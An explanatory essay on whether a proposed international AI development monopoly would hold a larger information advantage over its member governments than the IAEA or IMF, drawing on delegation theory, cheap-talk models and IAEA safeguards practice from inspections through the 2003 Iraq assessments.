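# Why an international AI monopoly's information advantage could exceed that of the IAEA or IMF

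## The three bodies and the judgement a member state has to make

Since 2023 researchers have proposed an international organisation with the sole right to build frontier AI systems, the most capable at a given time. Governments would join this organisation (the "AI body") by treaty, stop frontier development on their own territory and share in what it produced. No such organisation exists.

A government invited to join the AI body would weigh money, sovereignty and security, as with any treaty. It would also have to ask how much it could find out about the world's only frontier AI systems without help from the body that held them. Members would rely on the body's reports to decide whether it should train a larger system, whether hospitals should use the present one, and whether to halt. A government that could not check those reports would mostly be choosing whether to trust the staff who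 wrote them, rather than using its own judgement.

Governments have faced milder versions of this problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports to them on nuclear material and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) on economies, and both employ specialists whom many governments could not match.

### The IAEA and the IMF

The IAEA and the IMF have much the same structure. Their member states leave most of the oversight to a governing board, a smaller group of people whom governments choose. The board picks the head of the organisation and supervises the work of the secretariat, the permanent staff who draft the reports and visit the countries concerned.

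Staff serve the organisation, not their home governments. The IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, bars the head of the agency and the staff from seeking or receiving instructions from outside it. The IMF's Articles of Agreement require that its staff "owe their duty entirely to the Fund". Few people would be persuaded by a report on one country's nuclear plants from officials who answered to a rival government, so this independence is a large part of the organisation's value to its members. It also leaves a secretariat some autonomy, meaning room to act on its own preferences where its members would have chosen otherwise. *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry* (Digges, 2026) reported that in December 2026 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, defended a decision to give one of the agency's highest posts to a Russian nuclear regulator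 whom Ukraine has sanctioned. The appointment is evidence of discretion, but not of a secretariat defying its members as a whole, since the protests came from Ukraine and the EU.

The IAEA's Statute, which opened for signature in October 1956, tells it to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not serve any military purpose. The agency helps countries with research and reactors, writes safety standards and applies safeguards, its measures for checking that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The Statute lets it demand operating records and send inspectors, who have access to the places, data and people they need to account for the material. Inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, and the Board must then inform all members and the UN Security Council. The agency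 has some 2,560 staff from over 125 countries, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington. The 35-member Board generally meets five times a year, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors* page. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. For 75 of them it concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. For another 61 it could conclude this only about the material they had declared, so even a mature inspectorate with treaty rights of access often reports a limited conclusion.

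By its own account, the IMF began in 1944 with 44 members and now has 191, about 3,100 staff and the capacity to lend about $1 trillion. It lends to governments in financial difficulty, trains officials, gives technical help and regularly reviews each member's economy and policies, which it calls surveillance. Its Articles oblige every member to supply the information that surveillance needs. A Managing Director heads the staff and chairs the Executive Board, whose 25 directors oversee the daily work and, under the Articles, sit in continuous session at headquarters. Governments choose the directors, but an official IMF history describes them as officers of the Fund who are "not just political representatives", and adds that their independence from their capitals varies a great deal. Votes depend mostly on each country's quota, the capital it pays in. The United States held 17.43 per cent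 of quotas in August 2025 (IMF 2025).

### The AI body as proposed

Two proposals describe the AI body in enough detail to reason about. The earlier is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no settled definition but usually means AI able to do most of the work people do. The consortium would be "the world's only advanced AI facility", and a global moratorium would make advanced development anywhere else illegal. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), gives the consortium an "exclusive mandate" over critical frontier research and promises democratic oversight of that research.

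The ban works through computing power. Developers create an AI system in a training run, a long calculation on thousands of specialised chips, whose size can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that computing power is an appealing target for regulation because chips are physical, countable and come from very few suppliers, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Under MAGIC, signatory governments would order cloud-computing companies to block any run above a set size, for which the MAGIC paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP, and would verify one another's enforcement. Later they would track and restrict the chips themselves.

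Hausenloy and colleagues favour a monopoly over letting companies build systems and then inspecting them, because a system may improve rapidly while it is still in training, and an audit of the finished product would come too late. Oversight has to be constant and include the power to abort a training run. They also argue that safer designs sacrifice some capability or speed, so the less safe system tends to win when developers race one another. A single developer could accept that sacrifice without losing a race. Under their proposal, the consortium would begin with systems no more capable than existing ones, expand only after proving them safe, and stop building if it could not prove safety. They do not address political feasibility, and they offer MAGIC as one possible scenario.

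The second proposal is newer. The philosopher William MacAskill set it out in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published in January 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", is named after the intergovernmental organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries important to the supply of chips, such as the Netherlands and Japan. Members would invest in the project, receive a return and agree to ban all frontier training runs outside it. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI.

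MacAskill's reasons for a monopoly overlap with those for MAGIC, with more weight on timing. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself, a developer without close rivals could slow down or pause, which MacAskill thinks could be hugely valuable even for a few months at a time. A sole developer could also favour less dangerous uses of the technology, and would find it easier to protect its systems from theft. MacAskill wants the monopoly to last at least a short time and no single country to end up in control. Forethought's comparison with regulated private companies lists concentration of power, abuse of power and less innovation as drawbacks. MacAskill holds the view tentatively, calls the note closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

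The draft treaty at the end of the note is looser than the summary at its start. It lets members train systems above 10²⁷ FLOP (a thousand times the MAGIC figure) if the project approves and if they accept checks that the new system could not meaningfully automate AI research. This affects what a government could know, because a country whose laboratories still trained very large systems, even restricted ones, would keep engineers with recent first-hand experience, which it would not under MAGIC.

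Some plans take the opposite approach. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which all AI research is public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, which would give governments many places to look for evidence. Official diplomacy has not come near a monopoly either. At the UN in September 2026, world leaders were still calling for pacing, coordination and help for countries with less capacity. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed those calls and asked for practical solutions. In the same week Miotti (2026), who co-wrote MAGIC, urged an outright ban on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. So any statement about how the AI body would behave is an inference from these proposals, the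 conduct of today's AI companies and the record of older institutions.

### What a member would have to judge

The claim to test is that the AI body would hold a larger information advantage over its members than the IAEA or the IMF holds over theirs. An information advantage is the share of a member's uncertainty about a question that only the organisation's report can remove. If a finance ministry has good figures of its own on a neighbour's inflation, the IMF's advantage over it on that question is small, however expert the IMF's economists are.

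An international AI monopoly could have a larger information advantage than the IAEA or IMF because its members would have less independent expertise. Some IAEA members run their own reactors, nuclear laboratories and intelligence services, and IMF members have central banks and statistical offices. The IAEA Statute also brings members' expertise into the agency's oversight by requiring the outgoing Board to reserve seats on the next one for the ten members most advanced in atomic technology. Under a strict AI monopoly, no member would have a frontier laboratory, and a similar rule would favour countries whose expertise dated from before the ban. That expertise would be very useful in the first year but probably much less so by the fifth. The AI body would be the main source of evidence about its own systems.

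An international AI monopoly could have a larger information advantage over its members than the IAEA or IMF has over theirs and still leave governments better informed than they are now. Hausenloy and colleagues call the present arrangement, in which a small group of companies develops AI behind closed doors, "highly informationally asymmetric", and they present MAGIC as an improvement on it, which it may be. A government could accept that the AI body would be harder to check than the IAEA and still prefer it to companies that owe the government no reports.

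A member state would have to judge the capabilities, risks and performance of the AI body's systems. It might be able to judge one of these well but be unable to judge another.

Capabilities are what the systems can do, whether or not anyone has asked them to do it. For example, a system might be able to find unknown flaws in banking software or design a pathogen. The AI body's own knowledge of these capabilities would have gaps. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that current systems often show unexpected abilities, some of which are discovered only after release to millions of users. A secretariat that kept its systems inside a secure facility might therefore know less about what they can do than a company with a popular product knows about its own, and the body's members would know less than the secretariat.

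Risks are the likelihood and size of possible harms, such as theft of a system, misuse by a customer or a government, or a system acting against its operators' intentions. To judge them, a member state has to assess the systems' capabilities, the body's security and safety methods, and the candour of its staff. The most important decisions depend on this judgement. Under MAGIC, a finding that a system is "proven safe" permits the next, more capable one. In MacAskill's draft, the date of deployment is one of the major decisions that need a two-thirds majority of members, who would vote using the body's own safety evidence.

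Performance means how well the systems do the work members use them for, including how often they err, what they cost and whether they beat the alternatives. It seems the easiest of the three to check from outside, because using a system produces evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's first outputs to be scientific breakthroughs such as new medicines, and a country's drug regulator can run or review a trial of a medicine without knowing anything about the AI that designed it. But good performance is weak evidence about risk, because a system could produce excellent medicines for years and still be able to do something dangerous that its users never tried.

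The IAEA and the IMF report mostly on their members, whereas the AI body would report mostly on itself. A government under review knows its own uranium stocks or budget better than any visiting inspector or economist, so it has the material to dispute a wrong report. If the government is hiding something, other members can compare the report with their own intelligence. The AI body's staff would build the systems, test them and describe the results to the board that decides on their funding and their next project. Nobody outside would hold the records needed to challenge an error or omission.

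The difference between the bodies is one of degree. The IAEA's Statute also requires its inspectors to examine the agency's own operations, including its handling of nuclear material in its custody, and the IMF has an Independent Evaluation Office that reviews the Fund itself. The AI body, for its part, might police its members to some extent. MacAskill's draft treaty has the project oversee large training runs that it has approved elsewhere. For those runs, its position would be roughly that of the IAEA towards a country with a reactor, since the member would hold the records and the body would ask to see them.

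## How to measure an expert body's information advantage

### Why knowledge gives officials power

The German sociologist Max Weber, writing in the 1910s, compared a ruler facing trained officials to a dilettante facing an expert. Officials learn facts by doing the job, and they keep the files, a "store of documentary material peculiar to themselves" in the translation that Caslon Analytics' *Secrecy guide* quotes. In the passage that Harper's printed in *Weber* (2009), Weber calls the "official secret" bureaucracy's specific invention and describes officials protecting their advantage by fighting every attempt by a parliament to learn from its own experts or from interest groups. He accepted that diplomacy and military matters need some secrecy, but complained that officials extended it far beyond those fields because it gave them power.

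Weber also thought that an absolute monarch had less control over officials than a constitutional king, because the absolute monarch heard only from the officials and not from their public critics. A member of the AI body could be in the absolute monarch's position, with full formal authority over the staff but nobody outside it to ask.

Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, applied Weber's argument to bodies such as the World Bank and the UN refugee agency. They argue that these bodies are independent because they control expertise and information, and because people defer to them for following impersonal rules and seeming to stand outside politics. The World Bank had far more influence on development policy than its share of aid money would suggest, which they attribute to its experts and its neutral, technical manner. They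 also argue that an organisation that evens out what governments know about one another opens a new gap between all of them and itself. The AI body might do this too. Canada could end up knowing as much about frontier AI as the United States, with both far behind the secretariat.

Delegation theorists, drawing on economics, see an international organisation's information advantage as the reason for having it. Governments hand a task to specialists who can do it better, so a body with no information advantage would be a waste of money. The danger is "agency slack", in which staff may do less than the members asked for or move policy towards their own preferences. Cortell and Peterson's *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations* lists four remedies from this literature: a well-designed mandate, careful screening of staff, duties to report, and several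 agents with opposing interests who check one another. A treaty could include all four, which makes this approach the most practical for a government.

Its weakness is that it has to assume what the staff want. Barnett and Finnemore note that a lawyer has interests before any client arrives, whereas states create international organisations and write their missions. The usual guess is that officials want larger budgets and wider responsibilities, yet many officials at NATO and at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed the expansion of their organisations. Cortell and Peterson combine the two approaches, using professional training and culture to explain what staff want, and the rules that members wrote to explain whether they can get it. That seems sensible, and it means members of the AI body should expect staff to disagree with them sincerely as well as out of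 self-interest. Researchers who have spent their careers building AI systems might sincerely accept a risk that a health ministry would not.

### Questions to ask about a report

An organisation's information advantage varies from one question to the next, so a member has to measure it claim by claim. Suppose the AI body reports that its new system is safe to give to universities. A member could measure the body's advantage on that claim as follows.

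1. Write down the claim in a form that could turn out to be false. "The system is safe" is too vague. "A person with no laboratory training could not make this virus after a month of the system's help" specifies a user, a time and a result. The member should do the writing itself. Barnett and Finnemore count the power to define categories among the main powers of international organisations, and show how much depends on the UN refugee agency's definition of "refugee". If the AI body's staff define "safe", they have settled part of the answer before anyone runs a test.

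2. List everyone else who could produce evidence on the claim. For the virus these might include university biologists, other governments' laboratories, intelligence services, the system's users and former employees of the AI body. Weber thought that private businesses were the one group who knew more than officials, and only about their own trade, because a mistake there could ruin them. So it is worth asking who would lose money if the claim were wrong.

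3. For each source, ask whether it is independent, how long it takes and what it costs. An independent source is one that the organisation does not control and whose errors are not the organisation's errors. A university could be free of the AI body's control and still repeat its mistakes, if it worked from the AI body's test data. Timing can matter as much as quality, since a trial that reports in a year is no help with a vote next month.

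4. Ask whether the member can check the claim without repeating the work. Finding the prime factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone can multiply them together to confirm the answer. In the same way, if the AI body reported that its system had found a flaw in a bank's software, the bank could test the flaw in an afternoon. A report that the system could not find such flaws is much harder to check, because a member would have to search for the ability and fail to find it, and a better search might have succeeded. Most claims about safety are of this second, harder sort.

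5. Ask whether the organisation gains from one answer. The AI body's next project might depend on a finding that the present system is safe. A weather office has no such stake in whether it rains.

The fourth of these also affects how much a member can infer when the body withholds information. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a paper in economic theory, divides most earlier studies into those where an informed party can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify whatever it discloses, and those where it can say anything. In the first case, members can assume that hidden test results are worse, because an organisation with good results would want to show them. But that inference fails if the organisation has a good excuse for secrecy, as the AI body often would. For example, a detailed record of how far a system got in designing a virus might help somebody make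 the virus.

### A formula for the advantage

The answers to these questions feed into a simple calculation. Statisticians measure how good a piece of evidence is by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. When the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, precisions add up. Let p0 be the precision of what a member believes before it gathers any evidence, s the combined precision of its own sources, and b the precision of the organisation's report, assuming for now that the report is honest. Without the report, the variance of the member's estimate is 1/(p0 + s). With the report, it is 1/(p0 + s + b). The share of the member's uncertainty that only the report can remove is therefore

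information advantage = b / (p0 + s + b).

Take p0 = 1 and b = 20, and consider three members: one with excellent sources of its own (s = 19), one with poor sources (s = 1) and one with none (s = 0).

| Member's own sources | Variance without the report | Variance with the report | Information advantage | Smallest error in the report that would stand out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 19 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 50% | 0.6 |
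| s = 1 | 0.50 | 0.045 | 91% | 1.5 |
| s = 0 | 1.00 | 0.048 | 95% | 2.0 |

The last column shows how far the report would have to be from the member's own estimate before the member could reasonably suspect something other than chance. This threshold is two standard deviations of the difference, expressed in units of the standard deviation of the member's initial uncertainty. The smallest error that a member with excellent sources would notice is less than a third as large as the smallest that a member without sources would notice.

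The numbers are illustrative and describe no real organisation, but the pattern holds whenever the organisation's report is much more precise than the member's starting beliefs. If every outside source disappeared, all three members would be in the bottom row. The organisation's advantage over the member with poor sources would rise only from 91 to 95 per cent. Its advantage over the member with excellent sources would rise from 50 to 95 per cent, and that member's uncertainty before reading the report would be twenty times as large. Losing outside sources would therefore most affect the strongest members, such as those with their own nuclear laboratories or large central banks. Weaker members would also lose indirectly if they had relied on the strong ones to object to bad reports.

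A member can become better informed even as the organisation's percentage advantage over it rises. If the member with s = 19 kept all its sources and the organisation became ten times as precise (b = 200), the advantage over it would rise from 50 to 91 per cent while its remaining uncertainty fell by about four fifths. A government comparing the AI body with another organisation should therefore look at the variance columns as well as the percentage. The formula is a rough guide for claims with a yes-or-no answer, but the same logic applies because independent pieces of evidence add up on the logarithm of the odds.

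The assumption of independent errors is the easiest to get wrong. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that sources with related errors are worth only a smaller number of independent sources, and that the limit on this number tends to be "remarkably low". When n sources are equally precise and the errors of any two have the same correlation ρ, they are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent sources. If ρ is 0.5, ten sources are worth 1.8 and a thousand are worth just under two. A member that commissioned ten studies, all based on the AI body's own measurements, might think it had s = 19 when the true figure was close to zero.

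### When the organisation prefers one answer

The formula measures what a member could learn from an honest report. What the member actually learns also depends on whether the organisation wants the same decision as the member. Crawford and Sobel (1982) set out the standard model of this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission*. An expert knows the truth, a decision maker does not, and the expert can send any message without penalty, which economists call "cheap talk". Crawford and Sobel proved that, where neither side could gain by changing its behaviour, the expert in effect reveals only a range within which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in part of the proof, but the theorem still holds.

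In the simplest version of the model, the safety of a new AI system lies on a scale from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (harmless), with every value equally likely beforehand. Members choose a number for how freely to use the system, and their best choice equals its true safety. The AI body would like them to choose a number higher by d, its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the number chosen and its own ideal.

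The body can credibly report a rough range but not an exact figure. If members believed exact figures, the body would add d to each one, and members who understood this would stop taking them at face value. With d = 0.2, the body can report either "below 0.1" or "above 0.1", and members respond with the middle of the range, 0.05 or 0.55. If the true value is exactly 0.1, the body wants members to choose 0.3, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no preference between the messages. If the true value is lower, the body prefers 0.05, and if higher, 0.55, so it does best by reporting honestly.

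Members can tell apart at most N messages, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)d is below 1. When d = 0.05, there are three messages, which remove about 81 per cent of the members' uncertainty, measured by variance. When d = 0.2, there are two, which remove 27 per cent. When d is 0.25 or more, only one message is possible, so the report conveys nothing, however much the staff know.

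The ranges also differ in size. With d = 0.2, a warning means the system is in the worst tenth of the scale, while a reassurance covers the other nine tenths. So if an organisation would rather give good news, a member should give more weight to its warnings than to its reassurances.

Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, notes that an expert with a small bias may prefer telling the whole truth to being vague, but cannot do so credibly, because an expert whom people trusted completely would have a reason to exaggerate. An honest secretariat would therefore gain from letting others check its work. Hiring better experts may not solve the problem. *Advice and Competence* (2025) describes tensions between an expert bureaucracy's competence and the quality of the advice a leader can expect from it.

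The model is more pessimistic than real life in one respect, because it includes only one report and no later consequences for errors. The AI body would report for years, and staff whose claims kept turning out wrong would lose their credibility and perhaps their jobs. This should make their claims about performance more accurate, but it would do much less for claims about rare, severe risks, where a disaster could be the first proof of an error.

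Moreno de Barreda shows that a government's own evidence can leave it worse off. In one example, the truth is 0, ½ or 1 with equal probability, and the expert wants a decision that is one third too high. A decision maker with no other evidence learns from the expert whether the truth is 0 or something higher, and its average loss is 0.042. If the decision maker also has a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, the expert can exaggerate more safely, because the signal will pull the decision back towards the truth. The decision maker can then no longer believe the expert at all, and its average loss rises to 0.071.

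This warning applies to mediocre evidence and doesn't show that governments should stay ignorant. A member with good enough evidence of its own would do better than either figure, even without the expert. Moreno de Barreda also describes work that reaches the opposite result. In one model, private information lets the decision maker cross-check an expert who cares about seeming honest, and the expert reveals everything. Which result applies to the AI body would depend largely on whether its staff faced consequences when a member caught them misleading it.

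### What a second expert adds

A member could also learn more by consulting a second expert, even a biased one. *A model of expertise* (2001) analyses a decision maker who consults two experts, one after the other. Consulting the second never helps if both lean the same way, but it always helps if they lean in opposite directions, and a chance for rebuttal can then bring out the whole truth. By this logic, a member would learn more from the AI body and a campaigner who wanted to shut it down than from the AI body and a contractor who sold its products. But both experts in the model know the truth, whereas under a monopoly the campaigner and most other critics would have seen little of the evidence. The closest substitute for an informed opponent might be a safety division inside the AI body, with its own budget and a reason to find faults.

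Real questions also have several dimensions, which helps the decision maker. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that full revelation is generally possible on such questions when there is more than one expert, however far the experts' interests diverge from the decision maker's. Roughly, the decision maker relies on each expert only for the part of the question where that expert has nothing to gain by misleading.

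People don't manage this very reliably. Vespa and Wilson, in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, had participants play a game of this kind in a laboratory. Receivers usually learned only part of the information, and learned all of it only in particular settings. Senders tended to exaggerate, and receivers used various rules of thumb to interpret their messages. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025), a theoretical paper with the same title, notes that the classic models give all the experts identical information. In its own model, the decision maker cannot fully learn the truth however many experts there are.

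*Decentralized Advice*, by Feddersen and Gradwohl, considers experts who each hold a different part of the relevant information, as separate teams in a large laboratory do. In its stylised model, the experts convey nothing if they all report to one receiver but can convey everything if they report to several. This is a reason to ask whether the AI body's teams would report only to its board or also directly to member governments.

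### Information advantage and autonomy

A secretariat may know far more than its members and still have little freedom to act against them. Weber similarly warned against inferring power from indispensability, since slave-owning societies could not do without their slaves, who had no power at all. Cortell and Peterson count an action as autonomous only if the staff take it unilaterally, it runs counter to what the membership as a whole intended, and the members cannot overturn it. A national weather service knows much more about the weather than the minister who oversees it, but gains little freedom from this because both want accurate forecasts and the minister can replace its head.

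An expert body can also have autonomy without an information advantage. Ukraine and the EU knew whom the IAEA was appointing when they protested against its choice of the Russian regulator. The Director General could make the appointment because of the powers of his office, not because he kept anything secret.

How easily members can overrule a secretariat depends partly on voting rules and partly on how much the members agree. If reversing a decision requires unanimity, a single member who is satisfied with the decision can protect the staff by blocking the reversal. If the two-thirds rule in MacAskill's draft treaty applied to reversals, members with just over a third of the votes could block them. Cortell and Peterson give the example of the World Health Organization, which did not issue travel warnings before the SARS epidemic. Its staff initiated the change in practice, but they could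 not have carried it through without at least the tacit support of some governments.

Overruling the AI body's staff would be hard in ways that no voting rule could fix. Weber thought that monarchs kept their officials in line partly because ambitious people were always waiting to take the officials' jobs. Under a monopoly, most of the people qualified to replace the AI body's staff would already work there. Members that depended on its systems for medicine or defence would also hesitate to stop them, even with a clear legal right to do so. And if the staff dropped a safety test and left that out of their report, the board would not know there was a decision to overrule.

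## What member states know about nuclear activity without the IAEA

Some IAEA members still have their own nuclear expertise because governments could not agree on a 1946 plan to put dangerous nuclear activities under a single international owner. An IAEA safeguards finding passes through several stages, and different people hold the evidence at each, so how much a member's own sources help it depends on which stage it doubts.

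### From declaration to Board

Every IAEA finding starts with what a state declares. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard kind for countries that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a government reports all its nuclear material and the design of its facilities, and then each change in its stocks. By June 2025, 144 states had also brought into force an additional protocol, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The protocol requires them to report related work that may involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), and to give inspectors access to more places.

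Each plant's operator keeps the original records, and the national authority keeps copies. Some regional bodies also keep records. The European Commission keeps accounts of civil nuclear material across the EU and sends its own inspectors, while Argentina and Brazil run a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. A government that exports reactor fuel also knows what it sold and to whom. Elsewhere, those who hold evidence besides the IAEA are mostly officials and companies of the inspected country, who might have reason to support a false declaration.

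Inspectors then count, weigh and measure. In 2024 they made more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities, by the IAEA's count. At a plant that handles uranium or plutonium as powder, liquid or gas there are few separate items to count, so the agency draws up a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The difference between the nuclear material a plant's records show and the amount measured at a stocktaking is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement has an error. Suppose a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium between two stocktakings, with a typical overall error of 1 per cent. The balance could easily be out by 8 kg even if nobody had taken anything, and 8 kg is roughly the amount from which the IAEA assumes a state could make a bomb. The agency therefore has to judge statistically whether an imbalance looks like chance.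 The operator has the figures to repeat this calculation, but other governments do not.

The IAEA supplements its accounting of nuclear material with seals and cameras. A seal on a storage cask shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit, and a camera records who came near. Inspectors use them to maintain what they call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that the material in a container is the same material they measured last year. The IAEA reported that this equipment failed in fewer than one use in a thousand in the year to June 2025, and some of it sends data straight to the agency's offices. Other member states have no comparable record, and confidentiality rules that the Board approved in 1997 restrict safeguards data to people who need it for their work. Members do understand much of the equipment, because several of them helped to build it. The United States, for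 example, supplied a system that measures cylinders of uranium gas at enrichment plants.

Inspectors also bring back samples. Some are small amounts of nuclear material, used to check the accounts. Others are dust wiped from surfaces, in which a few particles can show that a plant has enriched uranium further than its owner declared. The agency has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and shares the analysis with 26 qualified laboratories in 13 states, including the United States, Russia and China, and at the European Commission.

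The IAEA does not tell laboratories where the samples they analyse came from, so a government whose laboratory finds highly enriched uranium particles cannot learn from that result who made them. But rival governments employ people who handle real IAEA samples and know what the methods can detect. The agency also regularly has laboratories inside and outside its analytical network compare results. If the secretariat exaggerated what a type of test could show, scientists in several countries would be able to tell.

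Satellite images are the easiest evidence for outsiders to get. The IAEA buys them from commercial companies, which also sell to private analysts, and combines them with trade data and open publications. The Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington, does similar work on Iran. In its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025), the institute judged that Iran had intended to put a new enrichment plant inside a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In June 2026 it complained that an IAEA report on Iran gave much less detail about the location of enriched uranium than Director General Rafael Grossi had given in interviews (Institute for Science and International Security, 2026). This kind of check is useful because it requires neither a laboratory nor the agency's permission.

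All this evidence goes to a state evaluation group, a team of IAEA staff who check whether it fits the state's declaration. For many states, the team also works out how the country could obtain material for a bomb and how long each route would take. Routes of two years or less get the most attention. Committees and senior managers review the team's work, and separate teams re-examine a selection of countries each year, but all the reviewers belong to the secretariat. Other member states therefore depend on the secretariat's judgement at this stage, much as members of the AI body would at almost every stage.

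Experts from the European Commission and 13 member states, including Russia and the United States, helped define the model of a hidden plant and the standard processing times that IAEA staff use to estimate how long a route would take. A member with its own specialists could therefore do a similar calculation for a neighbour without the neighbour's confidential data.

The Director General reports the year's conclusions to the Board, where a member with contrary evidence can object in front of the others. The Board also releases a summary to the public. In August 2025, the IAEA told members that it could no longer draw any conclusion about thirteen states. These states still have an old type of agreement for countries with very little nuclear material, which does not require them to send an initial report of their stocks or admit inspectors.

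### What the agency borrows from its members

Some of the governments best able to check the IAEA also help to equip it. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), a paper on what the safeguards department needs from donors, lists 24 support programmes, run by 23 states and the European Commission. These programmes worked on 281 tasks in the year to June 2025. The regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, but the paper says that building new capabilities "depends heavily" on extra money and help in kind. One of its 17 top priorities is to increase capacity for analysing environmental samples, partly by qualifying new laboratories.

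The agency also relies on its members for places to train inspectors. Of the 78 courses it ran for safeguards staff that year, 34 took place outside Vienna, mainly at members' nuclear facilities, because inspectors need to practise in real plants.

This dependence narrows the secretariat's information advantage, because engineers in the member states know the instruments they designed, including what might fool them. It also gives those members leverage, since a government could withdraw its help if it lost confidence in the agency, though it could also do so to avoid an awkward finding. But helping to design an instrument doesn't give a member access to its results. Norway could help design a camera without knowing what it recorded in Japan.

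The help also comes from a minority of states. The IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states in mid-2025. Of these, 23 ran their own support programme and 13 had a national laboratory in the network, although EU members can also draw on the Commission's expertise. The figures on dependence therefore mostly describe what about two dozen governments could check.

### Intelligence from members

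A few governments intercept messages, recruit officials and operate their own satellites, so they know things about other countries' nuclear work that inspectors could not learn by following the rules. The IAEA's Statute asks members to share information they think would help the agency, and some share intelligence.

After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had been visiting regularly. Western intelligence services had also missed most of the programme.

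North Korea was a better example of the IAEA and national intelligence working together. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The IAEA's analysis of samples suggested it had done so more than once, and American satellite images showed what appeared to be hidden waste sites that could settle the question. In February 1993 the United States showed the images to the IAEA's Board in a closed session. The Board backed a demand for access to the sites, which North Korea refused.

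James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace think tank, argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014) that inspectors and intelligence agencies complement each other. Inspectors cannot search a whole country for signs of a hidden plant, as agencies can, but they may have a legal right to enter one, which agencies do not. In the North Korean case, the samples showed that something was wrong and the images showed where to look.

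Governments are often reluctant to share intelligence, since publishing a photograph or a transcript can reveal how they got it. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) that an international organisation can solve this problem by keeping the intelligence secret. Using new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and all known cases of nuclear proliferation, they found that when the agency strengthened its protection of secrets, members shared more intelligence and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

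The first half of that result seems easier to accept than the second. The agency did much of this strengthening in the 1990s, when the Cold War had just ended and the discoveries in Iraq had alarmed governments, so members might have shared more anyway. A fall in suspected facilities could also have had many causes. The arrangement has a drawback too, as Carnegie and Carson point out, because it gives well-informed governments a subtle influence over the organisation.

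Mark Hibbs, a journalist and analyst who has followed the IAEA for decades, has written about the same worry among the agency's members. A government that supplies intelligence can steer the secretariat without lying, by passing on what it knows about its rivals and withholding what it knows about its friends. In 2013 member states asked the secretariat to explain its plans to evaluate each country as a whole, using every kind of information. Russia was among the sharpest critics of these plans. The Director General replied with a long set of clarifications, the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

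Such clarifications can settle how staff should treat intelligence, but other members still do not learn what a particular government supplied. A government that finds an IAEA report and an American assessment in agreement may think it has two independent sources when both rely on the same intercepted message. The United States would know which message it had handed over, but a country that had supplied nothing would not. The secretariat's independence is therefore hardest to judge on hidden programmes, where most members have the least evidence of their own.

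### Iraq in early 2003

In January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes suitable for making nuclear weapons and that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa. The United States gave the IAEA copies of documents that appeared to record a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger. On 7 March IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that the documents were "not authentic". He also reported that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets.

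Less than two weeks before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei contradicted the agency's most powerful member by reporting that letters about a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were not authentic. Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. IAEA staff had compared the letters with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and found that one, dated 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. They had no secret source, and any government with copies of the letters could have made the same comparison. In July, the White House conceded that the uranium claim should not have been in President Bush's State of the Union address.

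Assessing the tubes took more expertise, but people outside the IAEA had it too. Specialists at the US Department of Energy, which had built its own centrifuges, had already judged that the tubes were probably for rockets. After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and interviewed the people involved. In 2004 it reported that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes and that it had found no concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme after 1991.

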